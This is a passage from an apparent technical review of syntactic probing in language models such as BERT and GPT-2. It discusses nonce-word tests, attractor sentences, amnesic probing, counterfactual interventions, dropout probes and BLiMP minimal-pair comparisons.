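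They concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning, and they explicitly did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The conclusion about meaning needs qualifying, because replacing a real word with an invented one also removes syntactic information. *Admires* can only be a verb and takes an object, whereas *sproves* could be a plural noun, and nothing about it shows whether it takes an object. A probe that ignored meaning would still do worse without this information.

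The treatment of word pieces may also have lowered the scores. When a model split a word, Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the hidden state of the first piece. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split unfamiliar ones, so this choice affects invented words more than real ones. GPT-2 computes each piece's state without seeing later pieces. If it splits *sproves* into *spro* and *ves*, the state the probe gets for that word contains no information about the ending, which is the main clue to the word's role. This may partly explain why GPT-2 scored below the chain. Averaging the states of the pieces, as Hewitt and Manning did, would show how much the choice matters.

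### Nonsense made of real words

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps and colleagues built a milder test. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective, adverb and name with a real word that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. A verb with a subject and an object could therefore be replaced only by another verb that takes both. They also corrected word forms, for example by changing *an* to *a* when *bicycle* replaced *apple*. The resulting sentences make no sense, but each word keeps its class and appears with the kinds of words it normally takes.

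They trained DepProbe on ordinary treebanks and tested it on both kinds of sentence. The table gives the probe's UAS on multilingual BERT and on mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, ordinary text | Loss on nonsense | mGPT, ordinary text | Loss on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
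| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The probes kept most of their accuracy on nonsense sentences, scoring at least 15.9 LAS points above every baseline, including networks with random weights. Some of the drop may come from ungrammatical sentences, since annotators judged only 78% of a small English sample and 73% of a German one to be grammatical.

mGPT lost more than BERT in every language. Arps and colleagues attribute this to its one-sided context, and a small manual check of errors supported them. When the words before a noun no longer suggest what is coming, BERT can still use the words after it.

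In an English comparison, RoBERTa and GPT-2 each lost 3.6 points of UAS, though GPT-2 started at only 53.1, so its score could not fall as far. Maudslay and Cotterell's average loss of 15.4 points is not directly comparable, because they used a different probe, a different score and larger models. Still, the difference is big enough to suggest that much of the loss on invented words comes from hiding each word's class and the words it usually appears with, and less of it from the sentence making no sense. Arps and colleagues also found that the probes did worse when they chose replacements by part of speech alone, without matching the syntactic context, which fits this explanation.

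Invented words also affect language models directly. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' performance on grammars with hierarchical rules and grammars whose rules depend on word position. The models did better on the hierarchical grammars, and this advantage was significantly smaller with invented words than with English ones, though it never disappeared. The experiment measured the models' behaviour without a probe, so a probe's lower score on invented words could partly reflect a change in the model.

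### Cues from neighbouring words

A word's hidden state also contains information about the words around that word. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small classifiers to predict a neighbouring word from a single hidden state of BERT-base. The classifiers chose among 8,282 words and had only 43,124 training examples.

| Word to identify | Best accuracy | Best layer | Accuracy from context-free vectors |
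|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 | 11.3% |
| Two positions away | 24.2% | 6 | 7.6% |
| Three positions away | 14.7% | 5 | 5.6% |

(The last column comes from ELMo's context-free vectors. BERT's starting vectors gave between 6% and 12%.)

These figures are conservative, because a near miss, such as *run* for *runs*, counts as an error but would be almost as useful to a probe. Based on these results, Kunz and Kuhlmann formulated the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines don't allow it. Context-free vectors contain no information about the neighbours, and control tasks only measure memorisation. A random network does mix in the neighbours, but a trained one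 may encode them more usefully, so even a large gap in probe accuracy between the two could come from that difference.

The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the order in which properties appear across BERT's layers. Parts of speech, which depend mostly on adjacent words, are easiest to decode from low layers, where those adjacent words are also easiest to identify. Syntactic relations are easiest to decode from the middle layers, as are the identities of words two or three positions away.

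Limiting the probe's training data also gave inconclusive results. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected that if BERT encoded syntax, its sixth layer would have the greatest advantage over its context-free vectors when examples were scarce. But the context-free vectors gave better results with up to 512 examples for deciding whether one word is the head of another, and with up to 1,024 for naming the relation. They suspected that a probe with so little data learns only the simplest relations, such as the one between *the* and its noun, which are easier to learn from context-free vectors.

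The hypothesis can be tested at least partly, because it makes predictions about particular edges. In the sentence about the chef, a probe that knew only the words around *was* would probably join it to *store*, not to *chef*. Evidence against the hypothesis therefore comes from edges the probe recovers correctly even though they span several words and pass over a nearer candidate.

### Closeness, depth and attractors

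For *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Pablo Diego-Simón and three colleagues generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary such edges. They trained structural and Polar Probes on ordinary sentences, using hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They measured how often the predicted trees contained the edge between a subject and its verb.

| Construction | Example | Effect of adding another level |
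|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* | Moves the subject further from its verb and adds an attractor |
| Centre embedding | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* | Moves the outer subject further from its verb, and adds a deeper clause whose subject and verb are adjacent |
| Right branching | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* | Adds a deeper clause at the end, with every subject still next to its verb |

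Each sentence had one to three levels. The nouns, which mostly referred to people, came at random from a small vocabulary. An attractor was therefore about as plausible a subject as the real one, so the probe could not use meaning to tell them apart.

Prepositional phrases lengthen the gap between subject and verb, but they also bring in attractors. To separate these effects, the researchers wrote simple sentences with adverbs as fillers, such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, where *mouse* is the only noun. Accuracy still fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the time subject and verb were three positions apart, so distance alone is enough to cause errors. When the edge between *mouse* and *moves* is missing, the tree connects *The mouse* to the rest of the sentence some other way, most likely through the adverb next to it. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than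 the structural probe's.

Depth affected accuracy independently of distance. In the innermost clause of a centre-embedded sentence, the subject and verb are always adjacent, yet the probes recovered the edge between them less often as the number of surrounding clauses grew. Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, accuracy was higher in deeper clauses because their subjects are closer to their verbs, so distance outweighs depth when the two conflict. In right-branching sentences, accuracy fell from clause to clause and then rose at the end. Linear distance can't explain this pattern because it doesn't change, and depth alone can't explain the final rise, so a clause's position in the sentence seems to matter too.

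One prepositional phrase was enough to cause attractor errors. On sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. Its most common error was to join the verb to both nouns and omit the edge between the preposition and its noun. The probe also had difficulty with that edge in ordinary treebank sentences. It made somewhat fewer attractor errors on BERT-large, which is plausible because BERT can use the verb when it computes the states for the two nouns.

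The probe also did worse when the attractor had the same grammatical number as the subject. It was more likely to miss the subject in *The mouse by the cat moves* than in *The mouse by the cats moves*. Agreement tests show the opposite pattern, with attractors causing errors when they differ in number from the subject. The results differ because an attractor that matches the subject favours the correct verb form in an agreement test, while the probe receives a sentence that already contains the verb. The singular *moves* rules out *cats* as its subject but not *cat*.

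This pattern may arise because the model uses agreement to work out the structure, as a good parser would, or because the probe places words with matching number closer together. When the researchers changed the verb so that it no longer agreed with its subject, the Polar Probe made more errors at every level of nesting. Both explanations predict this, so the result doesn't show which is right. People also make more mistakes with attractors and ungrammatical verbs, but *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* calls the resemblance superficial because people have no trouble with a sentence that has one prepositional phrase.

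Word predictability had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy. The researchers measured predictability by surprisal, −log p(w), where p(w) is the probability a language model gives a word based on the words before it. In treebank sentences, edges between surprising words were about as easy to recover as those between expected words. In the generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent. Since long edges also tend to involve deeper words, the researchers trained another classifier on all these features to predict whether the Polar Probe would find a given edge. Linear distance and depth were again the best predictors.

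### Scores for each relation

Vigneaux and colleagues looked for similar effects in ordinary text by scoring each of the 42 dependency relations in the Penn Treebank separately. For a relation λ, their score is

UASL(λ) = Σₛ |Eₛ(λ) ∩ Êₛ| / Σₛ |Eₛ(λ)|

where Eₛ(λ) is the set of true edges of that type in sentence s, and Êₛ is the set of predicted edges. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by how many edges each relation has. The probe never receives the labels, so UASL measures how well it finds edges of a given type, not whether it can name them.

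In all five models, probes recovered a verb's objects better than its subjects. Distance may account for much of this difference. Nine in ten direct objects are within four words of the verb, while the same share of subjects are within seven words, and of subjects of passive verbs within twelve.

To test how much distance explains the probe's scores on each relation, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a line relating UASL to the logarithm of linear distance. The fit was almost perfect for negation and auxiliary verbs. It was very poor for clausal complements, such as *he needs cookies* in *I think he needs cookies*, because the probe found these edges about equally often at every distance, even though they span the widest range of distances of any relation. A probe that only joined nearby words could not do that. However, the probe might have learned which verbs introduce such clauses. In newspaper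 text, many of these verbs are probably forms of *say*.

The second factor in their analysis was the diversity of the heads. They measured it with a version of entropy that takes similarity between words into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head. Z(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the context-free vectors of x and y, with negative values set to 0. Suppose a relation has two heads, each the head of half its edges. If the two words are unrelated (Z = 0), the diversity is 1 bit, as with ordinary entropy. The diversity falls to −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.42 bits, if their similarity is 0.5, and to 0 if their vectors point the same way.

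For BERT-base, a regression over the 42 relations gave

UASL ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 m + 0.163 s − 0.082 H

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of linear distance. One more bit of diversity lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. Doubling every distance lowers it by about 17 points, if the logarithms are natural ones. The spread s has a positive effect because, at a given mean, a relation with more spread has more short edges, and these are easy. The three factors together explain 73.6% of the variance between relations (R² = 0.736). In the other four models, R² ranged from 0.609 to 0.746, and every coefficient had the same sign. The diversity of dependents had no comparable effect.

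Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "direct object" as a single abstract relation, it should not matter how similar the verbs are. But the probe might cause the same pattern, because it has to fit one linear map to all the heads of a relation. This is harder when their vectors vary more, however abstract the model's representation is. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It also describes differences between relations, so it doesn't show that the probe decides individual edges by distance.

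### A model trained on shuffled sentences

If word order provides many of the cues, a probe should find much less in a model trained without normal word order. Vigneaux and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that other researchers had pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS peaked at 0.093, compared with 0.815 for BERT-base. The effect of distance vanished, with a coefficient of −0.002, and R² fell to 0.195. They concluded that the effects of distance and diversity are not artefacts of the score or of the treebank.

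The ranking of relations by difficulty also changed. Fixed expressions such as *as well as* were among the easiest for the probe on BERT but among the hardest on the shuffled model. The paper suggests that models may learn such relations by detecting familiar word sequences, which would be a cue from neighbouring words rather than a parse.

The shuffled model's score is suspiciously low, which weakens this evidence. Joining words at random gives a UUAS of about 0.10 on a 20-word sentence, and Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 0.268 on word vectors without any context. The shuffled model never scored above 0.093, even at the first of the 13 points probed, where the vectors contain just the words and their positions. Something other than missing syntax may therefore have lowered the score, such as a problem in matching tokens to words. The shuffled model was also compared with BERT-base rather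 than with a normally trained RoBERTa. Running the same procedure on that RoBERTa would show whether the shuffling caused the collapse. And if nearly every relation scores close to chance, there is little variation for distance or diversity to explain, so it is not surprising that their effects disappeared.

### Why invented words hurt but surprising words do not

The results for invented words suggest that probes depend on meaning, while the results for surprisal suggest that they don't. The two tests change different things. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, but a surprising word in a treebank is still a real word that appeared many times in the model's training data, and its hidden state can indicate that it is a verb that takes an object. An invented word provides none of this information.

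The nonsense sentences of Arps and colleagues fall between these cases. They put real words in unlikely combinations, and both language models in the main comparison predicted them less well than the originals. The probe's score for English on multilingual BERT fell by less than four points. Together, the three tests suggest that probes rely more on each word's class than on whether the words make sense together. Using word class is a fault only if the probe uses nothing else, since a person parsing a sentence also needs to know which words are verbs.

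Surprisal is also a poor measure of whether two words fit each other in meaning, the cue that matters most here, because a rare word can be surprising and still fit its verb. A more direct test would swap the subject and the attractor, as in *The dog by the tree barks* and *The tree by the dog barks*. Both sentences have the same words and tree shape, but in the second the meaning favours the attractor. A probe that joins *barks* to *dog* in both sentences is relying on meaning, while one that joins it to the nearer noun in both is relying on distance.

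### Faults of the probe, its training data or the model

Defenders of structural probes can argue that cues don't explain the whole score. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that trained probes recovered far more edges overall than raw hidden states or linear distance did. On invented words, BERT kept a 20-point lead with the perceptron probe. These results are good reasons to reject the idea that probes merely join neighbouring words, but they don't rule out a combination of cues. Neither a chain of neighbouring words nor a raw distance shows how well a trained probe could do using word class, position and neighbouring words together.

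The failures also have several possible explanations. When a probe misses the subject in *The mouse by the cat moves*, the model may store the structure in a form that no linear map can recover. The probe may instead have learned to favour short edges, because edges between adjacent words are by far the most common in its training data, the English Web Treebank. Or the language model may not have represented the sentence correctly. The paper that presents the generated sentences lists all three explanations and adds that a suitable prompt before the sentence might improve the hidden states.

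Retraining can separate the second explanation from the other two. If a probe trained on many long edges and attractors succeeds on new constructions with new words, the hidden states already contained the structure, and the original training sentences had failed to teach the probe to find it. Maudslay and Cotterell recommended retraining with invented words but did not have enough of them. If retraining fails, the next step is a non-linear probe that still uses only two hidden states at a time. If this probe succeeds on the trained model but fails on an untrained network, that would suggest the linear map was the problem. If it also fails on the trained model, a fault in the model becomes more likely, though not certain, since no set of probes covers every way of storing a tree.

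### Checking a new result

A researcher with a high UUAS on ordinary text can check it against these cues in the following order.

1. Report accuracy by relation and by linear distance, for the trained model and for the same architecture with random weights. If the trained model leads only on edges between adjacent words, closeness and neighbouring words may explain the result.
2. Test the same probe, without retraining, on nonsense made of real words in their usual syntactic contexts. A large loss indicates that the probe relies on likely combinations of words. Use invented words only as an additional test, with the hidden states of all their pieces averaged.
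3. Test it on sentences with attractors and on sentences with adverb fillers, and report the subject's edge and the attractor's edge separately. Include attractors that match the subject in number and attractors that don't.
4. Compare sentences that share their words but differ in structure, or in which noun the meaning favours. Treat each matched set as one observation. Chen and Chin, for instance, based their standard errors on 1,000 sets of sentences, not on 3,000 separate sentences, and corrected for the number of tests they ran across layers.
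5. If the probe fails any of these tests, retrain it on sentences of the kind it failed on, and hold back some words and constructions for testing, before attributing the failure to the language model.

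## Testing whether the model uses the recovered structure

A tree that a probe can recover may not affect the model's predictions. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states in a way that should erase or alter the tree, then measuring how the model's predictions change. Other studies compare models' probe scores with their accuracy on tests of grammar, which is easier but gives weaker evidence.

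### Why decodable information may be idle

Each later step of a model multiplies the hidden state by its own weight matrices. If all of these matrices map some direction in the space to zero, a change in that direction cannot affect the output. The probe has a separate matrix, fitted to a treebank, and nothing in its training makes it use the same directions as the model.

A network can also encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made training sets in which a chosen property could not help. In one, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. They trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data, then probed both versions for the property. The table gives the probe's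 accuracy on an LSTM that averages its hidden states into one sentence vector; guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Starting word vectors | Ordinary data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | Pre-trained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of subject | Pre-trained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Tense of main verb | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of subject | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |

The probe was about as accurate whether or not the property could help with the task. Pre-trained word vectors account for much of this accuracy, but even without them the networks encoded both properties to some extent.

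In a second experiment, the task was to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, so networks may encode the *c* partly because they have spare capacity.

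The experiments used small networks with one vector per sentence and probed for properties much simpler than a tree. Syntax is also far more likely to help a language model predict words than a random *c* is to help with first letters. The experiments therefore show that a network can encode information it doesn't use, but they don't establish that language models do this with syntax.

### Removing a property from the hidden states

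If a model uses a property, deleting that property from its hidden states should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT-base.

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Replace each hidden state h with (I − W⁺W)h, where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This removes the directions that the classifier uses, so that Wh becomes 0 for every word.
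3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until its accuracy is within one point of always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the resulting states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing any direction from a hidden state can damage it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more harm than removing the random directions. The table gives their results for words that BERT had to predict from context alone. Before any removal, its accuracy was 57.0% on the data for the first three properties and 57.7% on the data for the others.

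| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to head | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

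The clearest result is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing the 240 part-of-speech directions lowered accuracy by almost 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by about two. Accuracy fell most on function words. On determiners, such as *the*, it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

The test failed for a word's relation to its head, such as subject or object, which is the property closest to what a structural probe recovers. The count of 820 removed directions exceeds the hidden state's 768 dimensions, so both the procedure and the random removal deleted everything. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the words visible to BERT. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1% after they removed 738 directions for the relation, and to 12.3% after they removed 738 random ones. They concluded that BERT uses dependency information, but the five-point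 difference is weak support because so little of the hidden state was left in either case.

A model can make little use of information that a probe easily decodes. A probe finds phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information from the last layer lowers BERT's performance by at most about 1.5 points. BERT may no longer use it by that layer, since removing it did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. Probe scores by layer don't reliably show where a model uses syntax. For hidden words, part of speech was accurately decodable only towards the last layers, yet removing it also did great harm around layer 3.

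Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much removing that property harms the model (p = 0.871). With only six properties, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to reach significance. The probe accuracies are also hard to compare, because always choosing the most common label gives 86% for named entities and 11% for relations. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, because the probe predicts them accurately but removing them has almost no effect.

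Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, which they took as evidence that the removal had been selective. But this is higher than the original 57.0% because the model now received the true part of speech of a word it could not see, and that extra help could hide other damage. For relations to the head, accuracy recovered only to 20.5%.

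A researcher could apply the same test to a structural probe by replacing h with (I − B⁺B)h. This removes everything that the probe's matrix B uses, so all its predicted distances become 0. With a probe of rank 64, it would remove only 64 of BERT-base's 768 directions. The researcher would then train a new probe on the remainder to check that the tree is no longer decodable, and compare the effect of the removal with the effect of removing 64 random directions.

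### Shifting a sentence towards another parse

Deleting information can show that it matters, but not that the model uses it in the way syntax requires. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) instead changed the hidden states of an ambiguous sentence to match one of its two parses.

One of their sentences is *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. The missing word is *were* if the woman saw that both were falling, and *was* if she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling. In a standard dependency analysis, *dog* attaches to *boy* in the first reading, so the two words are one edge apart. In the second, the path from *boy* to *dog* runs through *saw* and *falling*, so they are three edges apart.

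Tucker and colleagues trained probes on every layer of BERT-large and then froze them. They computed the hidden states for the sentence with the blank and chose one of the two parses as a target. The loss measured how far the probe's predictions were from that parse. They then used gradient descent to change the hidden states and lower this loss. BERT's remaining layers turned the altered states into probabilities for the missing word. They repeated the procedure for the other parse, starting from the original states.

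With a linear distance probe, the change is easy to write down. If the predicted distance between words i and j is too large, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes the changes

hᵢ ← hᵢ − 2η BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

hⱼ ← hⱼ + 2η BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

Both changes are combinations of the rows of B, so they affect only the part of the hidden state that the probe uses. (Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately and so can move slightly outside this part. It still leaves a coordinate alone if the probe gives it no weight.)

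Comparing two valid parses of one sentence helps to control for general damage to the hidden states. Damage might make BERT's predictions worse, but there is no reason it should favour *were* after a shift to one parse and *was* after a shift to the other.

When Tucker and colleagues intervened using distance probes, BERT's predictions followed the chosen parse, but interventions using depth probes had little or no effect. The team found no similar effect in a BERT model further trained to answer questions, such as *Who had the telescope?* about the sentence *The girl saw the boy with the telescope*. Probes also recovered trees well from this model, so either it did not use the trees or the intervention missed the information it used.

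The positive result also has another possible explanation. When *and* joins two nouns into one subject, that subject is plural. The directions that bring *boy* and *dog* together may therefore overlap with those that encode plural number, and the intervention could change the verb by changing number rather than the tree. A second set of sentences avoids this problem because it tests a choice between kinds of word rather than between singular and plural. In *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*, a word like *she* makes *vet* the object of *scratched*, while a word like *immediately* makes it the subject of *ran*.

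### When a model stores syntax twice

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, pointed out that a null result can be misleading if a model stores the same information in more than one place. Suppose a hidden state encodes one parse as (1, 1) and the other as (−1, −1), so either number alone identifies the parse. The model uses only the first number, and the probe uses only the second. An intervention through the probe then changes (1, 1) to (1, −1). The probe's prediction switches to the other parse but the model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

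To look for such redundancy, they estimated how much information each half of a BERT hidden state has about the depth of its word. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two halves of the state Z, and D is the depth, their test for shared information is

I(Z; D) < I(Z₁; D) + I(Z₂; D)

At layer 4 of BERT-base, the first half of the hidden state had 2.2 nats of information about depth (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second half had 2.6 nats, almost as much as the 2.7 in the whole state.

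This is weaker evidence of redundant syntax than it seems. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that half of a hidden state might identify the whole sentence, and therefore determine the depth of every word, without storing those depths. If so, an untrained network might pass the same test. The estimates also look too high, since 2.7 nats is the uncertainty of a choice among about 15 equally likely depths, and most treebank sentences are much shallower.

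In 2022, Tucker and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not depend on these estimates, called a dropout probe. During training, it sets a random share of its inputs to 0, choosing them anew for each batch of examples, so it can't rely on one copy of the information. In the example, the probe would learn to use both numbers, and an intervention would change (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which would also change the model's output.

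They tested this on BERT-base with non-linear probes of three layers, each trained with five random seeds. Depth probes again had little or no effect without dropout, but a much larger effect when 40% of inputs were dropped. Among probes that brought the hidden states equally close to the target parse, those trained with more dropout changed the predictions more. Interventions in earlier layers usually had the greatest effect. Tucker and colleagues also found signs that some models with further training use syntax, and they improved a question-answering model's performance by shifting its hidden states towards the correct parse. The null result from 2021 therefore looks more like a failure of the probe than a fact about such models.

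However, dropout tends to make a probe use everything that correlates with syntax trees, including part of speech and grammatical number. Intervening through such a probe is less likely to miss a real effect of syntax, but more likely to change other properties too. Researchers should therefore use probes trained with and without dropout, and test what else each intervention changes.

### Interventions in left-to-right models

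Shifting hidden states towards a complete tree makes sense for BERT, but GPT-2 has to predict each word before the sentence is complete. The relevant structure for GPT-2 is therefore an incremental parse state, which records the attachments so far and the words that still need a head or a dependent. After *The chef who ran to the store*, for instance, *chef* still needs a verb, while *store* already has its place in the relative clause. A model that tracked this could use this information to predict a verb that suits *chef*.

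In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape and colleagues (2022) trained probes for incremental parse states. Agarwal and colleagues report that Eisape's team also intervened on GPT-2's hidden states while it generated text. This tests the structure when the model could use it to choose the next word.

Other interventions have changed a single grammatical feature. Tucker and colleagues cite 2018 work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who changed the verbs an LSTM predicted by altering its representation of whether the subject was plural. Graichen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on Gemma 2B, in which shifting some of the model's internal vectors for Spanish sentences toward those for English sentences reversed the number of the predicted verb. These experiments are good evidence that models use an encoding of number,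 but they don't show how a model determines which noun is the subject, a task a syntax tree would help with.

### How an intervention can mislead

The later layers of a model learned to process the hidden states that earlier layers produce. If an altered state is unlike any of these, the output may show only that the model has malfunctioned. Removing random directions is a partial control, because it tests how much harm the loss of dimensions does by itself. But hidden states may vary more along some directions than others, and removing a high-variance direction changes the states more. A stricter control would match both the number of removed directions and their variance. For shifts towards a parse, the control would be a shift of the same size in a random direction.

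An intervention may also change properties other than the intended one. To check for this, researchers can train separate probes for number, part of speech and word identity before the intervention, then see whether the probes' predictions change after it. If they do, the experiment needs sentences, like the ones about the vet, in which those properties and the tree predict different words.

Null results are harder to interpret because an intervention on one layer can have little effect even if the model uses the property. This can happen even without redundant copies in the same hidden state. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT and then trained probes on later layers. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later probes lost only about 6 to 13 points. The intervention removed only what a linear classifier could find,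 and later layers apparently recovered part of speech from non-linear information or from other words.

The choice of sentences also limits what a positive result can show. The 243 sentences like the one about the boy and the dog combine three choices for each of five words, so they are far from independent. A significance test that treats them as 243 independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is. Adding new verbs and sentence types would be better than adding combinations of the same words.

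### Minimal pairs

Tests of grammar avoid these difficulties because they leave the hidden states alone. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. In *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*, a model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. Its accuracy is the share of pairs for which

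log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

so guessing gives 50%. A left-to-right model's score for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a model like BERT, researchers hide one token at a time and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives the hidden tokens.

Good test sets vary the pairs so that simple preferences aren't enough to pass. For example, Kulmizev and Nivre test *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* together with *The key to the cabinets is on the table*. A model that always preferred *are* would get the first right but fail the second.

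BLiMP, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues used, has 67 test suites, each with 1,000 pairs of English sentences generated from templates. The suites cover 13 grammatical phenomena, including agreement and restrictions on which parts of a sentence a question word can come from.

### Comparing probe scores with minimal pairs

Agarwal and colleagues tested 21 left-to-right models, seven that read in both directions and four that combine both designs. The models ranged from 14 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a probe that picks each word's head. They subtracted each word's context-free vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning, then applied the best probe of each kind to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

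Better hidden states could raise both a model's probe score and its accuracy, even if neither depended on the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also trained a control probe, which predicts how similar two words of the same class are according to context-free vectors. The table gives the main results for the structural probe.

| Level | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | UUAS and accuracy across the 32 models | Slope 0.133, p = 0.117 |
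| Each of 13 phenomena | The same, corrected for 13 tests | Significant only for the agreement of words like *themselves* (p = 0.019) |
| Four difficult suites | Whether the probe finds the crucial edge and whether the model passes the pair | In three suites, the two outcomes match in 40–60% of pairs for most models |
| Single sentences | UUAS for pairs a model passes and pairs it fails | Significantly higher for passed pairs in at least five models in only 8 of 67 suites |

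At this slope, a model with a UUAS ten points higher is about 1.3 points more accurate on average. The other two syntactic probes predicted accuracy no better. The orthogonal probe had a slope of 0.127 (p = 0.157), and the probe for heads had a slope of zero. The control probe also had a slope of 0.127 (p = 0.165), so over BLiMP as a whole it predicted accuracy about as well as the structural probe.

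Agarwal and colleagues were cautious about the one significant phenomenon because the control probe also produced one significant result. Its score predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms (p = 0.009), although it contains no information about trees. They concluded that probing for syntax does not predict how well a model does on tests of grammar, and that such tests remain the best measure.

This conclusion is sound for choosing between models. Someone who needs a model with good grammar should test its grammar, because UUAS is a poor substitute. But the results do not establish that probe scores and accuracy are unrelated. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the overall slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, which includes both no relation and a gain of three points in accuracy for every ten points of UUAS. With only 32 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.35 to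 be significant, and the observed correlation was about 0.28.

The slopes for the 13 separate phenomena also vary more than the corrected p-values suggest. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 13, the next by 12, and so on. Without it, five slopes would be significant, three of them positive and two negative. Correcting for multiple tests is right, but these results are as consistent with a mixture of weak relations as with no relation at all.

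### Why a model could use its trees anyway

When most models score high, there is little variation for a probe to explain. Graichen and colleagues found that the best transformers match or exceed human accuracy in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories, and that the median model scores over 85% in every agreement category. This ceiling could hide a relation between probe and model scores in the overall results, but it can't explain the results for the four difficult suites. Agarwal and colleagues chose these suites because earlier models had done poorly on them, and both probe and model scores on them varied widely.

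In one of the difficult suites, the model has to prefer *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* to the same sentence with *aggravates*. The relevant edge connects *prints* to *aggravate*. If the probe finds this edge in 60% of sentences and the model passes 70% of pairs, the two outcomes will match in 54% of cases even if they are independent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Match rates of 40–60% are therefore close to chance when both scores are moderate. These rates are the study's strongest evidence that the edge a probe finds is not the one that determines which sentence the model prefers.

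In a left-to-right model, though, the two measurements use hidden states from different positions. GPT-2 assigns probabilities to *aggravate* and *aggravates* from its hidden state for *vase*, before it has processed either verb. The probe measures the distance between *prints* and *aggravate*, so it needs the hidden state for the verb, which the model computes later. A model could represent *prints* as the subject, assign the correct verb a higher probability, and then encode the link between them in a form that a distance probe misses. A probe for incremental parse states, applied at *vase*, would more closely match the model's verb prediction.

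Besides finding the subject, the model must represent that *prints* is plural and select the matching verb form. The probe can therefore recover the correct edge in a pair that the model gets wrong. The probe can also miss the edge because an attractor is closer to the verb, and this error may come from the probe rather than the model.

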